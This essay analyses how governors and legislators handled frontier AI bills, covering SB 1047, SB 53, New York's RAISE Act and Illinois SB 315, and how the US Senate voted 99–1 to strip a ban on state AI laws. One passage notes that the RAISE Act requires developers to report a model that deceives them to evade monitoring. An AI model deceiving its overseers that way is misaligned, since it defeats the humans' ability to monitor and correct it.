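Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and JB Pritzker promised to sign SB 315 before he received it. A governor's decision is in one respect better evidence than a legislator's vote, because it normally determines whether a bill becomes law. All three governors are Democrats, as were the majorities that passed the bills, so the conflicts in California and New York were not between parties.

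### Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's approach but accepted much of the case for it. He agreed with the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that the state might well need its own rules if Congress did nothing.

Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047 was that it picked out models by their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill would indeed have missed a dangerous model that was cheap to train. According to the digest reproduced by CalMatters, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year from 2027, but those updates would have moved the computing threshold rather than replacing it with a test of risk.

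Newsom's signing of SB 53 a year later weakens this explanation for the veto, because that law also picks out developers by computing power and revenue. One could reply that a disclosure law creates less false security because it promises less safety, but Newsom did not make that argument in 2024.

He also wrote that the bill ignored whether a system was used in risky settings and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". This is partly right, because every covered model would have needed a safety protocol, testing and audits, regardless of how customers used it. But a developer that found no unreasonable risk in testing could still have sold the model for any use.

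Newsom's last objection was that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which is hard to check against the bill's text. The bill would have produced evidence by requiring developers to test their models, but it imposed its duties without waiting for the results. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the suggestion that the bill had no empirical basis "patently absurd" and complained that Newsom faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough.

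When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote mostly about its size-based threshold and did not mention the ban on release, the shutdown capability or the yearly audits. SB 53, which he signed, dropped those three duties but kept a threshold based on size. His two decisions therefore suggest that he objected more to the duties than to the threshold.

The midpoint rule also applies to governors. On the illustrative scale, SB 53 is at 2 and SB 1047 is at 5. Newsom signed SB 53 and vetoed SB 1047, which puts his ideal point between 1 and 2.5, the same range as for the five Assembly members who voted no on SB 1047 and aye on SB 53.

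Governor Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI in 2024, according to KQED's *California Blinks* (2024). But he vetoed SB 892, which would have set standards for AI that the state buys and was one of the milder AI bills the Assembly passed on the same day as SB 1047. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024) reprints his reasons, mainly cost and disruption to work his administration had already started.

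### Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Hochul did not have to decide on it until December. Industry groups that had failed to stop the bill in the legislature spent the autumn pressing her to reject it, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported. In December she sent legislators a draft that crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with text taken almost word for word from California's SB 53. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025), legislators thought the California law too weak to accept, and the talks stalled. David Dayen of *The American Prospect* reported that the two sides had ten days to agree. Hochul signed the bill on the last day, 19 December.

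| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Final terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Developers with revenue above $500 million, as in SB 53 | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Safety plan | A protocol that includes detailed testing procedures | A framework describing the developer's approach | A framework describing "in detail" how the developer handles risks |
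| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty for later violations | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |

Legislators also got a new office in the Department of Financial Services to run the law. This may be their most important gain over California's version. Under the final text, published by the New York State Senate, the office can write regulations and consider new reporting and publication requirements without going back to the legislature. But its power to add requirements is limited to information and does not let it decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

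The 72-hour deadline is a smaller win than it looks because it now applies to fewer incidents. Under the June text, a developer had to report the theft of a model if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final text, it must report the theft only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt. San Francisco Public Press (2026) therefore went slightly too far in concluding that developers would have to report only after harm had occurred.

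A few changes made the bill stricter. The June text defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, while the final law lowers the threshold for a catastrophe to just over 50. Smaller frontier developers must now also report incidents. But replacing the threshold based on computing costs with one based on revenue exempts companies that have raised a lot of investment but sold very little. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) notes that the change may also exempt Chinese developers, which tend to have lower revenues.

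Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). Her objection has some merit. The June text required developers to put "appropriate safeguards" in place without defining the phrase, while the final text lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. But Hochul could have defined the vague terms and kept the ban on release. Instead, she made the paperwork more specific and removed the standard that a model had to meet.

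Both sponsors presented the outcome as a success. Alex Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Andrew Gounardes was more candid about Hochul's insistence on California's approach, telling San Francisco Public Press that "we could not get them to see our point of view". If the bill passed at 4 and Hochul offered 2, the final law is probably a little above 2, so the legislature gave up more than Hochul did.

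### Pritzker's promise to sign

In Illinois, Governor Pritzker supported SB 315 without such a fight. On 27 May 2026, the day the House passed the bill, he wrote that he looked forward to signing it, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Vows to Sign AI Safety Bill*. IAPP's *Notable AI privacy bills hit finish line* reported that the legislature had not yet sent it to him. When he signed it in July, he said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation, according to Capitol News Illinois.

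This shows that Pritzker would accept yearly audits, which Newsom has never had to decide on separately, but it probably doesn't show that he would have signed SB 1047. Pritzker's emergency management agency had asked for some of the May amendments, so his administration had a chance to raise objections before the floor votes. Newsom's office also helped refine SB 53, but Wiener told KQED that the governor's office did not engage with his on SB 1047 while that bill was moving through the legislature. A governor who helps shape a bill early has less reason to veto it, and the legislature then votes on a text that already reflects what the governor will accept.

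### Could the legislatures have overridden their governors?

The California Constitution requires the votes of two-thirds of all members of each chamber to override a veto. New York also requires two-thirds, and Illinois three-fifths.

| Bill | Ayes in the lower chamber | Needed to override | Ayes in the Senate | Needed to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 48 | 54 | 30 | 27 |
| SB 53 | 59 | 54 | 29 | 27 |
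| RAISE Act | 119 | 100 | 58 | 42 |
| SB 315 | 110 | 71 | 52 | 36 |

SB 1047 was the only one of the four bills without enough votes to override a veto. It was six votes short in the Assembly. Even if both Democrats on sick leave had supported it, an override would have needed votes from at least four members who were present but had not voted for it.

SB 1047 was unusual among the bills Newsom vetoed in 2024 because it passed only one chamber with a majority of more than two-thirds. CalMatters (2024) found that 170 of the 189 vetoed bills (90%) had passed both chambers with such a majority. About 96% had done so in at least one chamber, which leaves roughly 11 bills, including SB 1047, that did so in only one.

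Neither chamber tried to override the veto of SB 1047. The Senate listed it among the vetoed bills it could reconsider, but the legislature was in recess and would have had to call itself back. Legislators normally have 60 days, not counting recess, to reconsider a vetoed bill, but in even-numbered years their session ends on 30 November and any remaining vetoes stand (Micheli, 2025, *Considering vetoed bills in California*).

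California's legislature last overrode the veto of a bill in 1979 and of a budget item in February 1980 (Micheli 2024, *Data on California Veto Overrides*). Dayen (2023) counted more than 8,700 vetoes since then without an override, even though Democrats first won two-thirds of the seats in 2012. In January 2012, Republican senator Sam Blakeslee tried to override the veto of a bill to keep state parks open (Los Angeles Times, *Republicans fail in rare attempt to override governor's veto*), but he lost 13–22 (Vassar 2012, *Blakeslee Attempts Veto Override*). This contradicts CalMatters, which wrote that nobody had attempted an override since 1979.

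Hochul signed New York's bill, so legislators had no veto to override, but the possibility of an override still matters for interpreting the bargaining. If an override had been certain to succeed and had no drawbacks, legislators would have had no reason to accept anything weaker than their own bill, because a veto would only have delayed it. They accepted a law close to her proposal, so they must have thought that an override would fail or that its drawbacks would be too great.

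Both are plausible. If 20 of the 119 Assembly members who voted aye had declined to defy the governor, an override would have failed. In City & State's *Democrats in the NY Legislature have supermajorities. They aren't using them* (2024), Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called overrides "nuclear options". Democratic consultant Hank Sheinkopf said members need the governor's agencies to get things done for their constituents, but another consultant, Jake Dilemani, thought Hochul probably wouldn't retaliate.

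### Bargaining with a governor who might say no

Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000), a study of US presidents, explains why an executive might veto a bill even when the legislature could have written an acceptable one. Legislators don't know exactly how much the executive will tolerate. After a veto, they conclude that it is less than they had hoped and send back a bill closer to what the executive wants. The theory predicts that important bills will often return in a weaker form after a veto, and that the executive will sign some of them.

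SB 1047 and SB 53 fit this model well. If having no law is 0 on a scale of strictness, SB 53 is 2 and SB 1047 is 5, then a governor whose ideal point is 1.5 will sign SB 53 and veto SB 1047, because he prefers any bill below 3 to no law. Wiener couldn't see Newsom's ideal point, but after the veto he had reason to think it was below 2.5. A bill at 2 would be signed if the ideal point was above 1, while a bill at 3 would need it to be above 1.5, so the weaker bill was the safer choice. Nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed an intermediate bill, such as the July 2025 version of SB 53, which included audits.

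Cameron's theory also makes the veto weaker evidence of an upper limit on Newsom's ideal point. A governor with an ideal point of 3 would prefer SB 1047 to no law, but might still veto it if he expected to get a bill nearer 3 the next year. The theory also isn't the only explanation for the weaker bill, because the report from Newsom's working group had given Wiener new recommendations to follow.

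The threat of a veto alone gave Governor Hochul most of the bargaining power in New York, as long as nobody expected an override. If no law is 0 on a scale of strictness and Hochul's proposal is 2, a legislator who prefers a 4 would still accept the proposal over no law.

*The Politics of Blame* (2001), by Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty, describes a legislature that passes a bill voters like and the executive can't accept, hoping that a veto will make voters think the executive is out of touch. The theory predicts that sponsors will refuse to compromise and then publicize the veto as widely as possible. That fits a fight between parties better than it fits these bills. Wiener weakened SB 1047 several times to help it pass, and Bores and Gounardes gave up the ban on release to get their bill signed.

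Some members may have voted aye expecting a veto, even if the sponsors didn't want one. Suppose a member with an ideal point of 0.5 dislikes SB 1047 and casts the deciding vote. The member's loss is (5 − 0.5)² = 20.25 if the bill becomes law and 0.25 if it doesn't, a difference of 20. If the member thinks a veto is 90% likely, the expected difference from voting aye falls to 2. Pleasing the bill's supporters might easily make up for that. Thad Kousser, a political scientist who studied California's Suspense File, told CalMatters that legislators are "happy to let the governor be the naysayer".

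Expecting a veto probably explains more yes votes in New York, where Governor Hochul often rewrites bills, than in California, where many Democrats did not vote yes. Illinois legislators had less reason to expect a veto because the governor's administration took part in the negotiations, so their yes votes are less likely to have depended on one.

The legislature's failure to override the veto of SB 1047 is almost no evidence of how much its members cared about regulating AI, because California's legislature has let every veto stand since 1980. On the same afternoon that it passed SB 1047, the Assembly voted 70–0 for Wiener's bill on companies that manage prescription drug benefits. Newsom vetoed that bill too, and Wiener wouldn't call for an override even though he described the veto as "really, deeply bad". The failure to override SB 1047's veto shows only that legislators didn't care enough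 about the bill to overcome what seems to be a very strong reluctance to defy a governor. Leaders would also have to agree to an override, so most of the 48 Assembly members who voted for SB 1047 never had a real chance to refuse one.

### Why the governors were more cautious

A governor is responsible for the whole state's economy, and Newsom clearly had this in mind. He opened his argument in the veto message by noting that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. At a conference that month, he said "I want to maintain our dominance" (Los Angeles Times, *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, 2024). Illinois, which has much less of the industry to lose, kept the audits that California dropped. New York fits this pattern less well, because much of the opposition to the RAISE Act came from companies and investors based in California.

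National ambition is a weaker explanation. KQED reported speculation that Newsom did not want to make enemies in the AI industry, but noted that his presidential hopes were on hold during Kamala Harris's campaign. Pritzker is also widely seen as a possible presidential candidate, yet he used SB 315 to attack Washington for doing too little. An ambitious governor could sign or veto such a bill, depending on whether voters or donors seem more useful. Newsom's overall veto rate in 2024 was also ordinary, at 15.7% compared with a recent average of about 15%.

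Lobbying explains more, partly because opponents had to persuade only the governor once each bill had passed. To defeat the RAISE Act on the Assembly floor, they would have needed to change the votes of 44 of the 119 members who supported it. For SB 1047, they would have needed to change eight votes.

Investors and a trade group tried hard to influence both governors. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed SB 1047, hired a lobbyist close to Newsom, according to Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. In New York, a group backed by the same firm spent more than $100,000 on online advertisements before Hochul's decision, according to San Francisco Public Press. Dayen found that the trade association Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway had recently held fundraisers for Hochul, and that her proposal did what Tech:NYC had asked for.

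The bill's supporters raised money for Hochul too. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser in October that brought in nearly $250,000, and some of Dayen's sources thought she had delayed her decision so she could collect from both sides. So money alone doesn't explain why she sided with the industry. SB 53 had also become law in September, which gave her a finished text and an argument about consistency between states. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* quotes her describing the result as a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states.

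A more generous explanation, which the evidence only partly supports, is that governors have the time and staff to find flaws that legislators miss. New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in a rush, while Hochul had six months with it, and her complaint about vague wording is the kind a careful reader would make. But fixing a drafting problem doesn't usually require replacing the whole bill, as she did, and Newsom's veto message doesn't identify a drafting problem. Newsom may instead have been cautious because he knew too little. Kousser told KQED that many people in Sacramento lacked the technical knowledge to predict what SB 1047 would do, and that a veto may have seemed safer.

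Legislators and governors may also disagree less than their decisions suggest. A legislator who knows that the governor will read the bill closely, hear out the industry and stop anything too risky can safely vote for a stricter bill than they would want enforced.

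## The US Senate's 99–1 vote against a ban on state AI laws

While New York was passing the RAISE Act in June 2025, Congress was considering whether to stop states from enforcing AI laws. Republicans had put a ten-year ban, usually called "the moratorium" (on regulation, not AI development), into President Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

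In *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*, Gross (2025) reports that Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, said the vote reflected how unpopular unregulated AI is with voters and legislators in both parties. She may be right that it is unpopular, but the tally is a poor measure of that because the ban's own author had abandoned it before senators voted.

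### The ban in the House bill

The House passed the bill 215–214 on 22 May. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* quotes the provision, which would have barred states and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years. The ban also covered laws on other AI systems and automated decision-making.

A vote for the House bill is very weak evidence of a member's view of the ban, because the bill also set tax rates, cut Medicaid and funded border security. Some members didn't know the ban was there. NOTUS reported that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later said she would have voted no if she had known about it. The bill passed 215–214, so her switch would have defeated it unless party leaders had found another vote.

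### Fitting a ban into a budget bill

Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate. Republicans held only 53 seats, so they used budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill on spending and taxes with a simple majority. But the Byrd Rule allows senators to remove provisions that have little to do with the budget. The Senate's nonpartisan parliamentarian advises on which provisions break the rule.

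A plain ban on state laws would probably have failed that test. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote it in early June as a condition on federal money. His version offered states $500 million for AI infrastructure through BEAD, a broadband expansion programme, if they paused their AI laws. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) quotes no senator defending the change on its merits, and a committee aide said the Byrd Rule had prompted it.

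Cruz's version appeared weaker than the House's ban because a state could keep its laws by refusing the money. Split evenly among the 56 states and territories in the programme, the $500 million comes to about $9 million each, which California or New York could easily do without. But Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording also put at risk the $42 billion that Congress had given BEAD in 2021, an average of about $750 million per state or territory.

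Pluribus News reported that the parliamentarian asked the committee to make clear that only the new $500 million was at stake. After the committee did so, she ruled that the provision satisfied the Byrd Rule, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Cantwell kept raising the issue anyway. A senator from a rural state could therefore have opposed the provision to protect broadband grants, without having a view on AI laws.

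### The deal between Cruz and Blackburn

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was one of the ban's most prominent opponents. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a weaker version that would last five years and exempt some state laws.

Under the text printed in the Congressional Record (2025), states could have gone on enforcing general laws on child online safety, unfair business practices and the use of a person's voice or likeness, among other subjects, provided these laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The text had no exemption for laws aimed at frontier developers. A state that took the federal money could not have enforced special design or documentation requirements for AI models. That restriction would almost certainly have covered the safety protocols in the RAISE Act, which was then awaiting Hochul's decision, and the disclosure duties that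 California adopted in SB 53 a few months later.

The text also gave some support to Cantwell's worry about the older money. It would have let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds" from a state that accepted any of the new money and then broke the condition, and it did not limit those funds to the new grants. A state could have avoided this risk by refusing the new money.

The agreement lasted about a day. Advocacy groups objected that Tennessee would lose its protections for children and artists through a loophole, according to Axios (2025). Reason reported that the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, expected the phrase about undue burdens to cause lawsuits and leave those protections open to challenge, but that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, thought the exemption would probably have saved them. Blackburn sided with the critics, saying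 in a statement quoted by Insurance Journal that the text was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most".

### The vote at 4:30 in the morning

Debate on a reconciliation bill ends with a "vote-a-rama", in which senators can offer one amendment after another and vote on each with hardly any discussion. This one began at about 9:30 a.m. on Monday, 30 June (The Washington Times, 2025), and lasted 27 hours, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling.

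During the night, Cruz called up the compromise, then withdrew it. He told the Senate that the deal "would have passed easily" but that the other side had backed out. He said many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" and suggested using a voice vote to adopt Blackburn's amendment, which would strike the whole provision. A voice vote would have kept senators' names off the record.

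Blackburn asked for a recorded vote instead. Ninety-nine senators, including Cruz, voted to strike the ban. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) gives the time of the vote as about 4:30 am.

The 99–1 result stands out from the other recorded votes around it that night because those were on contested measures. The two before it and the three after it were all on Democratic amendments, which failed by votes of between 47–53 and 49–51. A better comparison is an amendment from the Republican John Kennedy, taken up shortly afterwards, on checking that Medicaid recipients were still alive before their bills were paid. Both parties accepted it and it passed by voice vote. A roll call would probably have produced a tally close to 99–1.

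A unanimous Senate vote can also show little commitment. When Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, offered an amendment that night to stop paying unemployment benefits to millionaires, she reminded colleagues that they had once approved a similar proposal 100–0, but that proposal never became law.

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the ban. He gave no speech on the amendment. Two days earlier, he had announced that he would not run again, which he said gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes as I see fit", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. He couldn't save the ban and had no election to worry about, so his vote is probably better evidence of his view of the ban than any other senator's vote is of theirs.

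### How many senators opposed a ban?

The Texas Tribune (2025) reported on 27 June, before the vote, that most of the Senate's 47 Democrats (including two independents who sit with them) appeared to support removing the provision. It named Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as the provision's strongest Republican opponents. Susan Collins of Maine later joined Blackburn's amendment.

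Three other Republicans had doubts. John Cornyn of Texas worried about how the ban would affect his state's new AI law. Jim Banks of Indiana was "torn", and John Curtis of Utah disliked federal restrictions on states but was undecided, according to PYMNTS's *Opposition To Proposed 10-year Ban On State AI Regs Growing More Intense* (2025).

| Group | Senators | Position before the deal collapsed |
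|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 47 | Most opposed the ban |
| Blackburn, Collins, Hawley, Johnson and Paul | 5 | Opposed, although Blackburn briefly accepted the compromise |
| Banks, Cornyn and Curtis | 3 | Had doubts |
| Other Republicans | 45 | In favour, undecided or unknown |

Removing the ban required 51 votes if every senator voted. The ban had 46 firm opponents if "most" Democrats means at least 42 and only the four Republicans named by the Tribune would have joined them in a close vote. It had 55 if every Democrat, all five Republican opponents and all three doubters would have voted to remove it. The best guess is perhaps 52, counting all the Democrats and the five Republicans.

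The true number could be outside that range. Seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the ban, so some of the other 45 Republican senators probably disliked it without saying so. But people counting votes at the time didn't think the ban was sure to fail. Hawley told NOTUS in late June that he did not know whether enough Republicans would support removing it. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, expected some version to stay in the bill.

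Cruz could have been right that the compromise would pass, even with 52 senators firmly opposed to any ban. The compromise would have shortened the ban from ten years to five, so a senator who wanted no ban could have voted for it in case the attempt to remove the provision failed. If Hawley, Paul, Johnson and Collins had instead joined every Democrat in voting against it, it would have had 49 votes, one short of the 50 that would let Vice President Vance break a tie. Cruz also had an obvious interest in saying that the deal would pass.

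Supporters of the ban had good reasons to vote against it once Cruz had conceded. A vote to keep it would not have changed the outcome, and would have put an unpopular position on the senator's record. A poll by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, found that Americans opposed the ban by three to one and Trump voters by two to one, PYMNTS reported.

Republicans also needed to pass the rest of the bill. Their leaders were still short of votes at 6 am, according to The Washington Times, and the Senate eventually passed the bill 51–50 with Vance's vote. Greene had threatened to vote against the bill in the House if it still included the ban. A Republican who liked the ban but cared more about taxes had good reason to remove it.

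Some senators may have had no opinion on the ban. When NOTUS asked Markwayne Mullin, an Oklahoma Republican, whether he supported the provision, he said he had been so focused on his own part of the bill that he hadn't paid attention to it. About a week later, he and nearly every other senator voted to strike the provision.

### Senators' stated reasons

Few senators explained their votes in detail. Eight of those who voted to strike the ban had given reasons for opposing or doubting it, in speeches, interviews or press statements:

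| Reason | Senators who gave it |
|---|---|
| Child safety | Blackburn, Cantwell, Markey |
| Artists' voices and likenesses | Blackburn |
| States' right to make their own laws | Blackburn, Curtis, Johnson, Paul |
| Consumer protection, including against deepfakes and robocalls | Cantwell |
| Broadband money | Cantwell |
| Jobs | Hawley |
| Effect on the home state's AI law | Cornyn |
| Catastrophic risks from frontier models | None |

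None of the eight mentioned frontier developers in these statements either, though some attacked large technology companies. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said Congress would not sell out children and local communities to "pad the pockets of Big Tech billionaires", according to The Seattle Medium. Cantwell said the compromise would give "AI and social media" a new shield against lawsuits and state regulation, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. Both remarks are consistent with wanting to restrain AI companies, but they concern harms to consumers and children, most of which SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not address.

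Eight senators are a small and unrepresentative sample, and reporters tend to quote the most familiar arguments. Still, senators had heard about catastrophic risk. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, was preparing advertisements quoting conservative politicians, including Cruz, on the danger of superhuman AI "going rogue", according to The Texas Tribune. Even some groups that work on AI safety preferred other arguments when lobbying. For example, Americans for Responsible Innovation told members of Congress that the ban could violate states' rights and weaken consumer protection.

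Greene's post on X may have been the closest anyone in Congress came to making the frontier argument in public. She wrote that nobody knew what AI would be able to do within a decade and that it could be dangerous to stop states from acting, according to AP's *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban*. Greene sat in the House, so she had no vote on Blackburn's amendment.

Blackburn objected to overriding state laws without passing federal protections to replace them, not to all federal bans. In her floor speech, she said that Congress had failed to legislate on online privacy, children's safety and artists' likenesses, and that states had acted in its place. After the vote, she wrote in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* that states had every right to protect their residents until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" on these subjects. None of the federal laws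 she asked for was about frontier models.

### What a vote to strike the ban implies

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois voted on whether to add rules. The Senate chose between letting states make rules and paying them not to, and neither option put any duty on developers. No state had a frontier AI law in force at the time. The nearly 100 state AI laws that Reason counted as protected by the vote dealt with other subjects.

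On the illustrative scale used for the state bills, the ban would keep the law at 0. If a senator cares only about how strictly the law treats frontier developers, and expects states to move it to 2 without the ban, a sincere vote to strike the ban implies an ideal point above 1, as it would for a vote on SB 53. But if the senator expects no state to pass a frontier law, the senator expects the law to stay at 0 either way, and we can't infer anything from the vote about the senator's position on frontier rules.

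Most of the senators who explained their votes also cared about something besides how strict AI law should be. For example, a senator might want no AI rules at all but believe strongly that states should govern themselves. If states move the law to 2, this senator loses 2² = 4 in satisfaction, but will still vote to strike the ban if leaving states free is worth more than 4 to them. Reason describes Rand Paul's objection as one about federal overreach, which is consistent with this position but also with wanting strict state laws. His vote doesn't show which he prefers.

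Some of the 99 senators who voted to strike the ten-year ban may have preferred a five-year ban to none. After Cruz withdrew the five-year compromise, senators could choose only between the ten-year ban and no ban. If no ban is 0 on a scale of strength, the compromise is 4 and the ten-year ban is 10, then a senator who most favoured the compromise would be 4 points from no ban and 6 from the ten-year ban, and so would sincerely vote to strike.

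### The case for reading the vote as restraint

The best evidence that senators wanted some restraint is that the ban failed despite powerful supporters. Google and OpenAI had backed the idea of taking AI regulation away from the states, according to Insurance Journal. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strike AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called the measure the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Trump's advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, as did Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

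The ban also had procedural advantages. It had already passed the House as part of a bill that Republicans badly wanted, and the parliamentarian had let it stay in the bill. An amendment to remove it would fail on a tie, so its supporters could lose three of the 53 Republicans and still keep it. If senators generally did what their party's leaders and the largest AI companies wanted, the ban should have survived.

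The strongest evidence about individual senators comes from the Republicans who opposed the ban while it still had a good chance of passing. Blackburn, Hawley and Paul wrote to Thune on 25 June asking him to drop it, which meant publicly criticising part of the president's main bill. Blackburn then broke an agreement with a committee chair that, according to Cruz, Trump had called "terrific". Because these choices were politically risky, they are good evidence that the senators put some state AI laws above the industry's wish for uniform rules. Their votes at 4:30 in the morning are much weaker evidence because the outcome was already settled.

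But senators also faced heavy pressure to oppose the ban, and Republicans who did so had support within their own party. Besides the governors, 40 state attorneys general opposed the ban, and 260 state legislators, 130 of them Republicans, signed a letter against it. The Republican Governors (2025) letter praised the bill as a whole but said that one small part threatened state protections against the misuse of AI. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary, led that effort, according to PBS.

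Trump may not have pressed very hard for the ban either. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, told AP that he had texted the president advising him to stay neutral despite pressure from Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz. When AP asked for Sacks's response to the vote, the White House said Trump fully supported the bill as the Senate had passed it. The White House was willing to give up the ban to get the rest of the bill, whether or not Davis's advice mattered.

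Republican distrust of technology companies also predates frontier AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who had first proposed the ban, told AP that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" made the difference. Many conservatives were still angry about how social media companies had moderated posts during the pandemic and around elections. That anger could lead them to support rules on frontier developers, particularly those that are also social media companies, such as Meta. But in July 2025 it led only to a decision not to block state laws.

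### When the ban came back

Supporters of a ban tried again within five months of the 99–1 vote, which suggests that not all 99 senators firmly opposed one. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Republican lawmakers were again seeking support for language to override state AI laws. This time they hoped to use the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill that Congress almost always passes.

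In a letter of 26 November published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025), members of Congress urged the leaders of both parties to keep a ban out of the defence bill and objected to an executive order Trump was reportedly planning. Negotiators then dropped the provision, according to state senator Mike Moore's statement *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*.

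This second failure supports the view that a real group in Congress was willing to block a ban. It is weaker evidence about Republicans than the first failure, because a defence bill, unlike a reconciliation bill, normally needs 60 votes in the Senate. Even if every Republican had supported the ban, at least seven Democrats would have had to join them, so the 47 Democrats could have stopped it without Blackburn or Hawley.

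On 11 December 2025, Trump signed the executive order, which told the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told federal agencies to identify "burdensome" state laws and withhold money, including for rural broadband, from states that would not give them up. Cruz's provision had used the same kind of pressure. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so each law remained in place unless a court struck it down or the state gave it up.

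The order was a test of how committed the 99 senators were. Congress can overturn an executive order by passing a law, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. That is 67 votes in the Senate, far fewer than had opposed the ban five months earlier. The order was still in place when Moore described the court cases against it. This is only modest evidence that the senators' opposition was shallow, because a law would also have needed to pass the House, and Republican leaders control what both chambers vote on. Senators may also have expected the courts to deal with the order.

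A recorded vote on preemption alone, held when its supporters thought they could win, would be a much better test. Neither the dropped defence provision nor the executive order led to such a vote. Sponsors have since moved towards combining preemption with new federal rules, as the bipartisan draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) does for frontier AI.

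In June 2026, the White House offered Congress a different trade. It would support the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age checks and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses, if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). These measures address nearly the same gaps in federal law that Blackburn had complained about on the Senate floor. A senator who opposed the 2025 ban to protect children and artists could accept the offer without contradicting their earlier statements, even if it left frontier developers with no state or federal rules.

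## Federal frontier AI bills that never reached a floor vote

By early December 2026, neither chamber of Congress had held a floor vote on a bill to put safety duties on frontier developers. The Senate had voted 99–1 against a ban on state AI laws, but senators had never had to accept or reject a federal rule in its place. Since September 2025, members of both parties have proposed requirements ranging from published safety plans to a licence for each new model. Without a roll call, the evidence comes from who sponsored or cosponsored these bills, what committees did with them, and who could hold them back.

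### From safety plans to licences

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the Senate in September 2025. It would require developers to put their most powerful models through a Department of Energy testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs. A year later, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed a bipartisan Hawley bill, apparently this one, among the AI proposals with no vote scheduled.

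In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, joined by two more members of each party, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It was a discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before formally introducing a bill. The duties that Roll Call describes are close to those in California's SB 53. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, though the maximum penalty of $1 million would apply per day rather than per violation. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the largest developers would face audits twice a year.

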